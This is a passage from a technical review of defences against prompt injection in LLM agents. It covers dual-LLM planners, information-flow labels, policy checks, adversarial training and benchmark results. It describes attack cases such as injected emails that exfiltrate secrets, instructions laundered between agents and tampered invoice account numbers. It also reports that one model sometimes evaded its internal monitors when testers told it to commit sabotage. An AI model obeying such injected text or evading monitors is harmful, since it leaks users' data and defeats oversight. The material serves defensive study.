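AG means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planner in ordinary language, and the planner tries to repair the program. No tool has run yet, so no untrusted text from a tool can influence the repair.

Some facts, such as who has access to a file, are unknown until the program runs, so CaMeLoT could check only 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on the AgentDojo benchmark beforehand. It leaves the other six to CaMeL. CaMeLoT treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. In a run of AgentDojo without attacks, both systems blocked the same 17 of the 97 tasks, but CaMeLoT did so before any tool had run.

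Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe plans for the security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed most of the plans to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test doesn't show how often a planner would produce such plans.

### Several applications and several agents

An assistant may use applications from many makers. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, assumed that some could be malicious, such as a ride-booking application that contains instructions for the model to inflate a rival's fares. They gave each application its own language model and memory, and ran it in a separate process called a spoke. A central hub reads the user's request and the applications' descriptions, and selects the ones the task needs. Applications can communicate only through the hub, in a fixed format and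 with the user's permission.

Suppose a malicious email contains instructions for the email application to fetch sensitive files from the user's cloud drive. The application has to send this request to the hub. The hub compares the request with its plan, which it made from what the user asked for, and warns the user if the plan didn't involve the cloud drive. Ordinary software can check messages that contain only a date or a number, but free text could contain an injection, so the user has to screen it or give permission in advance.

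IsolateGPT stops attacks from spreading between applications, but it doesn't stop attacks within one. An email application can meet all three conditions by itself, and its model reads the malicious email directly. The main remaining protection is that the user must consent before the application sends anything. Separating the applications added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries that Wu and colleagues tested.

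Attacks can also spread between agents that each have CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL, without any policies on data. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database. The planners of the orchestrator and the database agent never saw it. But the orchestrator's program included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator's messages as requests from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore read the instruction as part of its task and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

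Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, control-flow integrity fails in any such hierarchy that has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

In multi-CaMeL, each message between agents consists of an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their tags when they pass to another agent, so policies can still apply to them.

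To test this, the researchers divided the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their methods might still succeed against GPT-5.5, as they did against every leading model in a large public competition. For the newer models, the case for CaMeL therefore depends more on its guarantee than on these scores.

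### When the instructions are in the data

A planner can handle some tasks that depend on data it never reads by writing a program with a condition, such as creating an event only if an email contains a meeting request. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Those agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker may still be able to influence which branch the program takes.

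A planner can't write a branch for a step it can't foresee. If the user says "do the tasks in Alice's email", the email determines which tools the agent needs. The planner can't do the job without reading the email, but if it does read it, an attacker who has added text to the email can choose the agent's actions. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of dual-LLM designs. A more capable planner wouldn't remove it, because the missing information isn't in the user's request.

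A milder form of the problem can affect ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL agents' failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes only the result of one tool call showed that another was needed. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the dates the program requested and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued anyway. A normal agent could have noticed the problem and changed its plan.

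Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the planner read untrusted text but restrict the tools it can use. A policy lists the calls the agent may make, including their arguments, and ordinary software blocks everything else. A language model writes the policy and updates it as the agent works. Their main example is a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email:

1. From the user's request, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
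2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts Slack messages to that account. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't include the tool for sending email, so the software blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

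Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether a policy change widens or narrows the set of allowed calls. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing new. An injection can make the model propose a new permission, but that permission can't take effect without approval.

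This guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because untrusted text can still determine what the agent does within the permissions that the policy already grants. Approval is also hard to get right, because the legitimate request in step 2 and the attacker's request in step 4 both arrive in emails. But only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore shows how well GPT-4o, which wrote the policies, resisted the benchmark's injections, but is little evidence of how well the approval step works. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

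Progent doesn't cover attacks that use only the calls a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, or attacks on the text of the agent's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result may cause a policy update to loosen the restrictions. An approver could prevent that by refusing every update that loosens them, but the agent could no longer carry out the to-do list.

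## The case for labelling data and checking every flow

A planner that never reads untrusted text can't do the tasks in Alice's email, because it can't find out what they are. Information flow control lets the planner read anything, while ordinary software records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every action. An agent can then use untrusted input, private data and outbound channels in one session, as long as the software blocks any action in which a stranger's text could cause private data to leak.

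Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks the method into three steps:

1. Label every piece of data the agent takes in with how far it is trusted and who may read it.
2. Pass the labels on to everything derived from that data. Security engineers call this taint tracking.
3. Before each tool call, check the labels against a policy, then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. A developer's agent with access to both reads the issue, then the private code, and posts the code as a public comment. Labels mark the issue as untrusted and the code as private, so once the agent has read both, the policy stops it from posting in public. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never triggers the policy and needs no approvals. The policy forbids the same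 combination as Willison's advice, but it applies to each action while the agent works, so nobody has to give up one of the three conditions in advance.

CaMeL also tags data and checks tool calls, but its planner has to finish its program before any tool runs.

### Labels and lattices

Costa and colleagues take their labels from a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Denning arranged labels in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

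The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, L for public data and H for secret data, with L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means that data may flow from the first label to the second. A public fact may go into a secret report, but a secret fact may not go into a public report. The simplest lattice for integrity, or trust, has T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Untrusted is the higher label because it is more restrictive.

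The symbol for the join is ⊔, so L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U. Each piece of data carries one label of each kind. If an agent combines a stranger's web page, labelled (U, L), with the user's bank records, labelled (T, H), the result is labelled (U, H), meaning it is untrusted and secret.

Two levels of confidentiality are too few for an office, where different people may read different documents. A label can instead list the permitted readers, and the join is then the intersection of the lists. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then for a text based on both:

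{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A may not read the second document and D may not read the first, so neither may read the combined text. Trust labels can work in a similar way by listing everyone who could have written the data. The join of two trust labels is the union of their lists, here {A, B, C, D}, because any of the four could have contributed to the result.

Reader lists can prevent leaks that involve no attack. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and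 the agent could reply.

A model could in principle make this judgment itself, but people can mislead it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works for Jane and knows Mark's mental health diagnosis. It has instructions to get Mark's consent whenever someone requests information. Instead of requesting information, Mark's ex-wife, Emily, shares a page of notes with a blank section for Jane, and the agent fills in what it knows about Mark's health. It doesn't ask for Mark's consent because the model doesn't recognise the blank section as a request.

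Shim and colleagues moved the check out of the agent's model. Their system labels records by origin and inspects every write and share, regardless of how the model interprets the action. This reduced leaks in the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. The system still needs a language model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, but that model doesn't receive the conversation that the attacker controls.

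### How FIDES checks an action

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an early agent that labels data as trusted or untrusted and keeps untrusted data out of its planning. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds confidentiality labels and lets the planner read untrusted data when a task requires it.

The language model is the hardest part of an agent to track, because software can follow a value through an ordinary program line by line but can't follow one precisely through a model. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that everything in the model's context influenced everything the model writes. The context's label is the join of the labels of all the messages in it. Any tool call the model generates gets that label, and so do the arguments it writes. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the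 call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

The supplier's email from the earlier example shows how this works. The conversation starts out trusted and public. When the agent reads the email, the context becomes untrusted, and only the user and the supplier may read what comes out of it. When the agent opens the old bank statement, the list of readers shrinks to the user alone. The model then asks to open a web address containing the account number, and FIDES checks the request against its policies. There are two basic ones:

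- Consequential actions. A tool call that matters may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- Confidentiality. A tool may send data only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. If R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set of people allowed to read the data, then R ⊆ S.

The web request fails both. The context is untrusted, and the attacker can read the channel but is not on the list of readers.

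The confidentiality policy by itself doesn't prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still choose the agent's actions, but could not make it send data to anyone not already entitled to it. The policy on consequential actions, by itself, allows the agent to share data with someone new if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, in which case the user presumably intended the release. Security researchers call this robust declassification because an attacker can't cause the release.

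Microsoft combines the two in a prototype policy for messages to a Teams channel. If the context is trusted, the message goes out. If the context is untrusted, the policy checks whether every member of the channel is allowed to read the message. If so, the message goes out. Otherwise, the policy prompts the user and lists the members who aren't allowed to read it.

### Hiding results from the planner

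Tracking labels this way makes a simple agent much less useful, because after it reads one email from a stranger, it can't take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by borrowing variables from the dual-LLM design, in which the planner sees only a name for each piece of data.

Unlike Willison's design, FIDES hides data only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, and it can apply this rule to each field separately. In a list of emails, for example, the planner might receive the arrival times, which an attacker couldn't have altered, but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies, so the context stays trusted.

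Each variable keeps its own label, so the planner can make a trusted call with an untrusted argument. A policy for sending messages can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted data, while allowing the message to contain text from the web.

If the planner needs information from a variable, it can inspect the variable, which copies the contents into its context and gives the context the variable's label. After inspecting a stranger's email, the planner is in the same position as the simple agent. It can instead query a quarantined model about the variable and specify the type of answer. The system enforces the type through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating any token that doesn't fit. The answer goes into a new variable.

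FIDES adds the type to the label. Types form a lattice too, ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), while a string has no fixed limit. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no in a consequential action but reject an untrusted string, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. This is a form of endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as safe to act on. Short answers can also leak little secret data, so a policy can use the same limit for declassification.

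### A meeting request in five calls

Costa and colleagues demonstrate all this with the data-dependent task from earlier, in which the agent checks three emails for a meeting request and creates the event if it finds one. FIDES needs five calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`. The emails are untrusted, so FIDES stores them as `#read_emails_0` and shows the planner only that name.
2. `query_llm("check for meeting", #read_emails_0, output=bool)`. The quarantined model reads the emails and has to answer true or false. FIDES stores the answer as `#query_llm_0`.
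3. `inspect(#query_llm_0)`. The planner sees the answer. If it is false, the planner stops here.
4. `query_llm("extract event details", #read_emails_0, output=dict)`. If the answer was true, the quarantined model returns the date, time and participants in the format that the calendar requires. FIDES stores them as `#query_llm_1`.
5. `set_event(#query_llm_1)`. The planner creates the event without having seen the details.

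A rule that only trusted data may influence a tool call would block the last step, because the planner has seen an untrusted answer in step 3. The policy therefore has to make an exception for single bits. An attacker who sent one of the emails can then change the answer in step 2 and so decide whether the agent creates an event, but can't make it do anything else.

The attacker can also corrupt the details in step 4, for example by adding himself to the participants. FIDES labels those details untrusted, so a stricter policy could check the arguments and stop the call. But that policy would also block legitimate meeting requests from outsiders, since their details come from the same kind of email.

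To handle a wider range of tasks, the planner can ask the quarantined model to choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An attacker can then influence which action the agent takes, but can't add to the list.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking with policy checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never copies private data, directly or through a chain of steps, to a place where an attacker can see it.

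The formal definition compares two possible states of the user's data, d₁ and d₂. They are identical in everything the attacker can observe and may differ in everything else, which the researchers write as d₁ =_L d₂. Let g be the combined effect on the data of any sequence of steps that the agent can take when it starts from d₁. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such d₁, d₂ and g:

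d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The property holds if the attacker sees the same thing when the same steps run on both sets of data. For example, two mailboxes might differ only in the user's account number. If one of the steps copies that number into a public web request, the two mailboxes produce different requests and the agent violates the property.

The definition holds the agent's steps fixed, so it doesn't cover implicit flows, in which an attacker learns something from the agent's choice of steps. It also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

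Noninterference is a stronger property than explicit secrecy because it also covers implicit flows. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would in effect bar an agent that may have read private data from using any tool with publicly visible effects. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, make the same compromise. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because an attacker can then leak data efficiently through the agent's choices. Their system also keeps a label for these choices, and they prove a form of noninterference that allows for the randomness of language models.

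Neither property protects the text of the agent's answers. An injection in a hotel review can still make the agent recommend the hotel. FIDES marks the answer as untrusted, so an application could hide it or warn the user.

### The security test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the planner and the quarantined model. They used a version of the benchmark's stock attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The policies varied by tool:

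| Kind of action | Examples | When the policy allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending or sharing text | Send an email, post to Slack, create an event | If everyone who would receive the text may read it and it contains no untrusted link, or if the context is trusted |
| Payments, bookings and account changes | Transfer money, reserve a hotel, change a password | Only if the context is trusted |
| Adding people to an event | Invite a participant | Only if both conditions hold |

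They compared FIDES with a basic agent, with an agent that hides untrusted results and can never look at them, and with a filter that has the model choose the tools the task needs at the start and removes the rest. The next table gives the number of successful injections.

| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| Tool filter | 20 | Not tested |
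| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Agent that never looks at untrusted results | 0 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even against the basic agent. Hiding data in variables keeps the context trusted, so the checks block fewer legitimate actions. Without the checks, FIDES was about as secure as the tool filter, because its planner could still inspect an attacker's text and obey it.

These counts include the researchers' manual corrections. The benchmark had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. In some of the cases the researchers rejected, the attacker achieved his goal, but through an action the policies allowed. One injection created a calendar event with no participants, which leaks nothing, and another made the agent praise a hotel. The zeros therefore mean that no injection achieved anything the policies were designed to prevent.

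The labels in the test were also unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted, as could easily happen in a real system.

The researchers did little or no testing on two parts of the design. They left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results provide little evidence about the one-bit exception in the meeting example. The policies on payments checked whether the context was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. If the planner decided to pay a bill in a trusted context and took the account number from a variable, the policy would allow the payment even if an attacker had written the number.

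Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to post the project's secret keys. FIDES lets the agent read both the report and the file of keys. But the file is private and comments on the report are public, so FIDES blocks the agent's comment or asks the user. If the developer forgets to label a tool, though, FIDES treats that tool's output as trusted and public.

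### Labels only become more restrictive

Each time an agent reads something, the label on its context either stays the same or becomes more restrictive, because the intersection of two reader lists can't be longer than either list, and adding trusted data to untrusted data doesn't make the mixture trustworthy. After a long session, the agent may not be allowed to send anything to anyone.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about the label on an agent's context. The first is that the label eventually stops changing. Each change must remove at least one reader or lower the level of trust, so in an organisation with 100 possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can change at most 101 times. The second is that if a policy blocks an action because the context is too private or too untrusted, nothing more that the agent reads can unblock it.

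Models make the problem worse because a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for what results, when every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Microsoft lists the same problem among the limits of its own software: after the agent reads one untrusted bug report, the rest of the run is untrusted unless someone explicitly drops the report from the context.

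Planners sometimes read data with restrictive labels when they don't need to. In one AgentDojo task, the user had named a Slack channel, but the planner in FIDES listed all the channels anyway, which made its context untrusted. PRUDENTIA, a later planner based on FIDES, shows the model the labels and policies so that it can avoid such mistakes. But many tasks require the agent to read data with restrictive labels and then act.

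### Working out which inputs mattered

One answer is to give an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it, instead of assuming that every input did. If an agent has 20 emails in its context and writes a reply that draws on two of them, the reply ideally needs only the labels of those two.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for a smaller set of inputs sufficient for a comparable response. It then generates the response again from those inputs alone and gives it only their labels. If the system chooses two emails out of 20, the model doesn't have the other 18 when it writes the final version, so it can't copy from them. Those 18 may still influence the response, because the system considered all 20 to choose the two.

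Siddiqui and colleagues tried two ways of finding the influential inputs. One retrieves relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, and the other uses a language model that bases its predictions on the most similar stored examples. They compared both with asking the model which label its output should have. In tests with an agent, their method gave a less restrictive label in more than 85% of cases.

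*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tool calls. The system estimates which earlier messages a proposed call depends on, and asks the user to confirm the call only when it can't establish that the call is safe. To make the estimate, it either uses a second language model as a judge or examines attention, the weights a model gives earlier tokens as it generates each new one. On AgentDojo, the system stopped all the targeted attacks and completed only 2% fewer tasks under attack.

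These estimates can be wrong in both directions. If the system misses an influential message, it drops a label that should have blocked the action, so the protection is no longer certain. A judge that reads the attacker's text might also be manipulated by it. Measures based on attention can also show influence where there is none. In an example from *GIF* (2026), an address in the input contributed nothing to the output, but an attention-based measure still gave it a 9% share.

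*GIF* replaces attention with a calculation of how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. It converts the result into an upper bound on the information that passes from input to output, and it can certify that the address in the example contributed no information. The bound is local, so it covers only small changes to that particular input, not every input the model could receive. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could use more precise labels of this kind, but they kept the cautious rule for simplicity.

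### Disposable branches

Kravchenko and colleagues keep the cautious rule too. In APPA, the agent does its risky reading in a temporary copy of itself, called a branch, which starts with the same conversation and label. The branch's label becomes more restrictive as it reads, but the main agent's label doesn't change. The branch has to inherit the label because the conversation may already contain private data. If it started with a clean label, the agent could remove the restrictions on that data by passing it through a branch.

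A branch can end in three ways. The agent can discard it, so nothing reaches the main conversation. The branch can return an ordinary result, which keeps its labels. Or it can return a few values in a fixed format that the main agent chose before the branch read anything. These values can be yes-or-no answers, numbers within set limits or choices from a closed list, but not free text.

For example, a customer support agent needs information from a public issue tracker and then has to update the company's database. If it read the tracker directly, it would lose permission to write to the database. Instead, it creates a branch and asks it for a ticket number, a severity and a component name. The branch reads the page and returns those three values, and the system deletes everything else the branch saw, including any instructions on the page.

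A quarantined query in FIDES serves a similar purpose, but the quarantined model answers one question and has no tools. A branch is an agent with tools, so it can follow links or run several searches before it answers. Its tool calls go through the same checks as the main agent's. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything it did in the outside world, such as sending a message.

The fixed format prevents the page from giving the main agent instructions, but the values can still be false or reveal private data. An attacker could make the branch report a trivial bug as critical, and a number within set limits can encode a secret. Whoever deploys APPA has to decide whether to treat such values as trusted and who may read them. If they don't make an exception, the values keep the restrictive label.

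Before each tool call, APPA works out what the context's label would be after the call and applies the policy to that label. One tool in the researchers' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A system that checked only the current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. After the call, APPA also checks what the tool returned before the model sees it, in case the tool's description was wrong.

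When APPA blocks a call, it also searches for a permitted way to continue. Depending on the reason for the block, the agent might first complete a required step, pass the data through an approved filter that removes secrets, use a branch, or get permission from an authority such as a manager. The authority's permission covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so the agent can't reuse it for anything else.

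No attack against APPA succeeded across two benchmarks and 1,320 runs. On one benchmark, a set of simulated office tasks, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs against agents built with Microsoft's FIDES software. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies didn't express several rules the benchmark tested, such as sending something exactly once or only after a required step. The comparison shows how much the protection depends on the policies, but it doesn't rank the two systems in general.

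### Labels kept between requests

An agent with memory can carry an attack from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday she tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the system has not kept a record that the details came from outside, the planner may obey the hidden instruction, or it may follow the right plan but send the money to the attacker's account.

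SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description, which records what the value represents, its format and the request that produced it. The planner wrote the explanatory part of the description on Monday, before any tool had run, so the attacker couldn't have influenced it. The description is enough for the planner to write a plan that retrieves the account number and passes it to the payment tool. The planner's context stays free of untrusted data, however much the agent has stored.

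When the plan retrieves the account number, the old label comes back with it. SPA checks the whole plan before any tool runs and rejects it if the payment tool requires trusted input. It doesn't send the reason back to the planner for another attempt, because an attacker might use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

SPA also labels the decisions in a plan. The label for a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ is:

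λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here λ(x) is the label of x, and pc is the label of whatever determined that the step would run. If a plan creates a calendar event only when an email contains a meeting request, the event depends on the email even if all the event's details came from the user. Tracking pc covers these implicit flows within the plan, which explicit secrecy leaves out, but it also makes SPA stricter than FIDES. SPA has no exception for a single bit, so it would reject the meeting plan if the calendar required trusted input.

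Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each of the 97 user tasks into two to five successive requests. With the label checks on, no attacks succeeded on the original benchmark and 0.2% succeeded on the new one. That 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan. However, on the original benchmark the checks stopped about 53% of runs before any tool ran, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

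The attack rates are weak evidence for the value of keeping labels. Even without label checks, only 0.3% of attacks succeeded on the new benchmark, and only 0.6% did when Girrens and Wang also let the planner read the stored values. They acknowledge that the stock attack barely tests delayed injections like the one in the Acme invoice. The tests do support the use of descriptions. With label checks off, when a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without seeing its contents.

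Coding agents keep much of their data in files instead of a special memory. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell (the program an agent uses to run text commands) that stores labels with the files. A file downloaded from an untrusted site is still labelled untrusted when another agent opens it in a later session, and no command can change the label. Flowsh gives each command's output the labels of all the command's inputs, including those that didn't affect the output. A file can therefore be labelled untrusted because of a download that had nothing to do with its contents, and the restriction then applies to every later session that reads the file.

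## The case for training models to resist and adding filters

Separated planners and labels limit what an agent can do with untrusted text. Companies that sell general-purpose agents rely more on training the model to ignore injected instructions, then add filters and monitoring to catch some of the attacks that still work. They don't expect to stop every attack. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI thinks the problem may never be fully solved. The companies aim to make successful attacks rare and difficult while preserving the agent's abilities.

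Those abilities are the main argument for this approach. Agents encounter text from strangers in browsers, connected apps and local files, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls this access necessary for real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent in Atlas, the company's browser, clicks and types in the user's own browser so that it can work with the same context and data as the user. The agent can easily meet all three conditions in one session. Under Meta's Rule of Two it would then need supervision, and a planner that never reads untrusted text couldn't do the tasks in Alice's email.

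OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to her, and her employer expects some of the lies to work. The employer still lets her talk to customers, but gives her rules, limits the refunds she can issue and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and to build those. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would.

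Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to make it send secrets from a conversation to a third party. In most cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its safety training. If the model is fooled, a system called Safe Url is meant to detect requests that would send out information the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Because Safe Url checks where data flows, even OpenAI's version of this approach doesn't rely entirely on the model.

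OpenAI's security chief has compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people had to learn to handle as the technology improved. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses. He thinks phones, which tightly restrict what software can do, have been much better protected. If he is right, the comparison supports restricting agents too.

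### How the layers work

Developers train models to follow an order of priority among instructions. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text that arrives through a tool should not redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. To teach this, OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models:

1. GPT-Red receives a scenario, a goal and control of one part of what the agent will read, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page.
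2. It writes an injection, observes how the defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. The defending model earns one when it resists and completes its original task.
4. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The training also rewarded the model for completing its task, since otherwise it could resist every injection by ignoring all the emails it reads. OpenAI found that the training left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities intact and didn't make it refuse legitimate requests by default. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that when OpenAI's automated attackers find a new class of attack after release, the company trains an updated model against it and uses records of the attack to improve its monitoring.

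A developer who can't retrain the model can change the prompt instead. One method, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task.

Detectors are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Many are small language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks, such as PromptGuard, which is part of Meta's open-source guardrail system, LlamaFirewall. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on the results of tool calls before its Claude models act on them. In some products it also offers auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out, so an attack has to get past both.

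OpenAI is sceptical of relying on input detectors alone. It says they usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising a well-written injection is as hard as recognising a lie, and detectors often lack the context to do it.

Developers can also remove tools that a task doesn't need. This kind of filter stopped most injections in Costa and colleagues' test of FIDES. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends limiting data access in the same way. Removing tools doesn't help when the attacker misuses a tool that the task requires, such as the one that sends a reply.

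As a further layer, OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, for signs of misbehavior. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. An injection could in principle give a similar instruction.

### Results against fixed attacks

Recent models do well against attacks that don't adapt to them. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models, and it builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying data and making payments. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, using attacks from the first half of 2026.

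| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that single attempts against the model succeeded 0.1% of the time. Test conditions differed between models, since Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on and the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection. The scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July, before Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, though the September test also changed how Anthropic's other safeguards worked.

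In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods.

The most striking result comes from browser agents. In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test environments, with 10 attempts in each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that this result applies only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. In September, Fable 5.1 with auto mode also stopped every attack in 110 environments. But those attacks came from earlier work against another model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had designed them to get past Fable 5.1 or auto mode.

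### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 12 published defences that Willison cites. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection, and the other two mainly with jailbreaking. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero.

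Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. An attack of this kind runs in a loop: it proposes some wording, scores the result and uses the score to write a better version. They used four methods:

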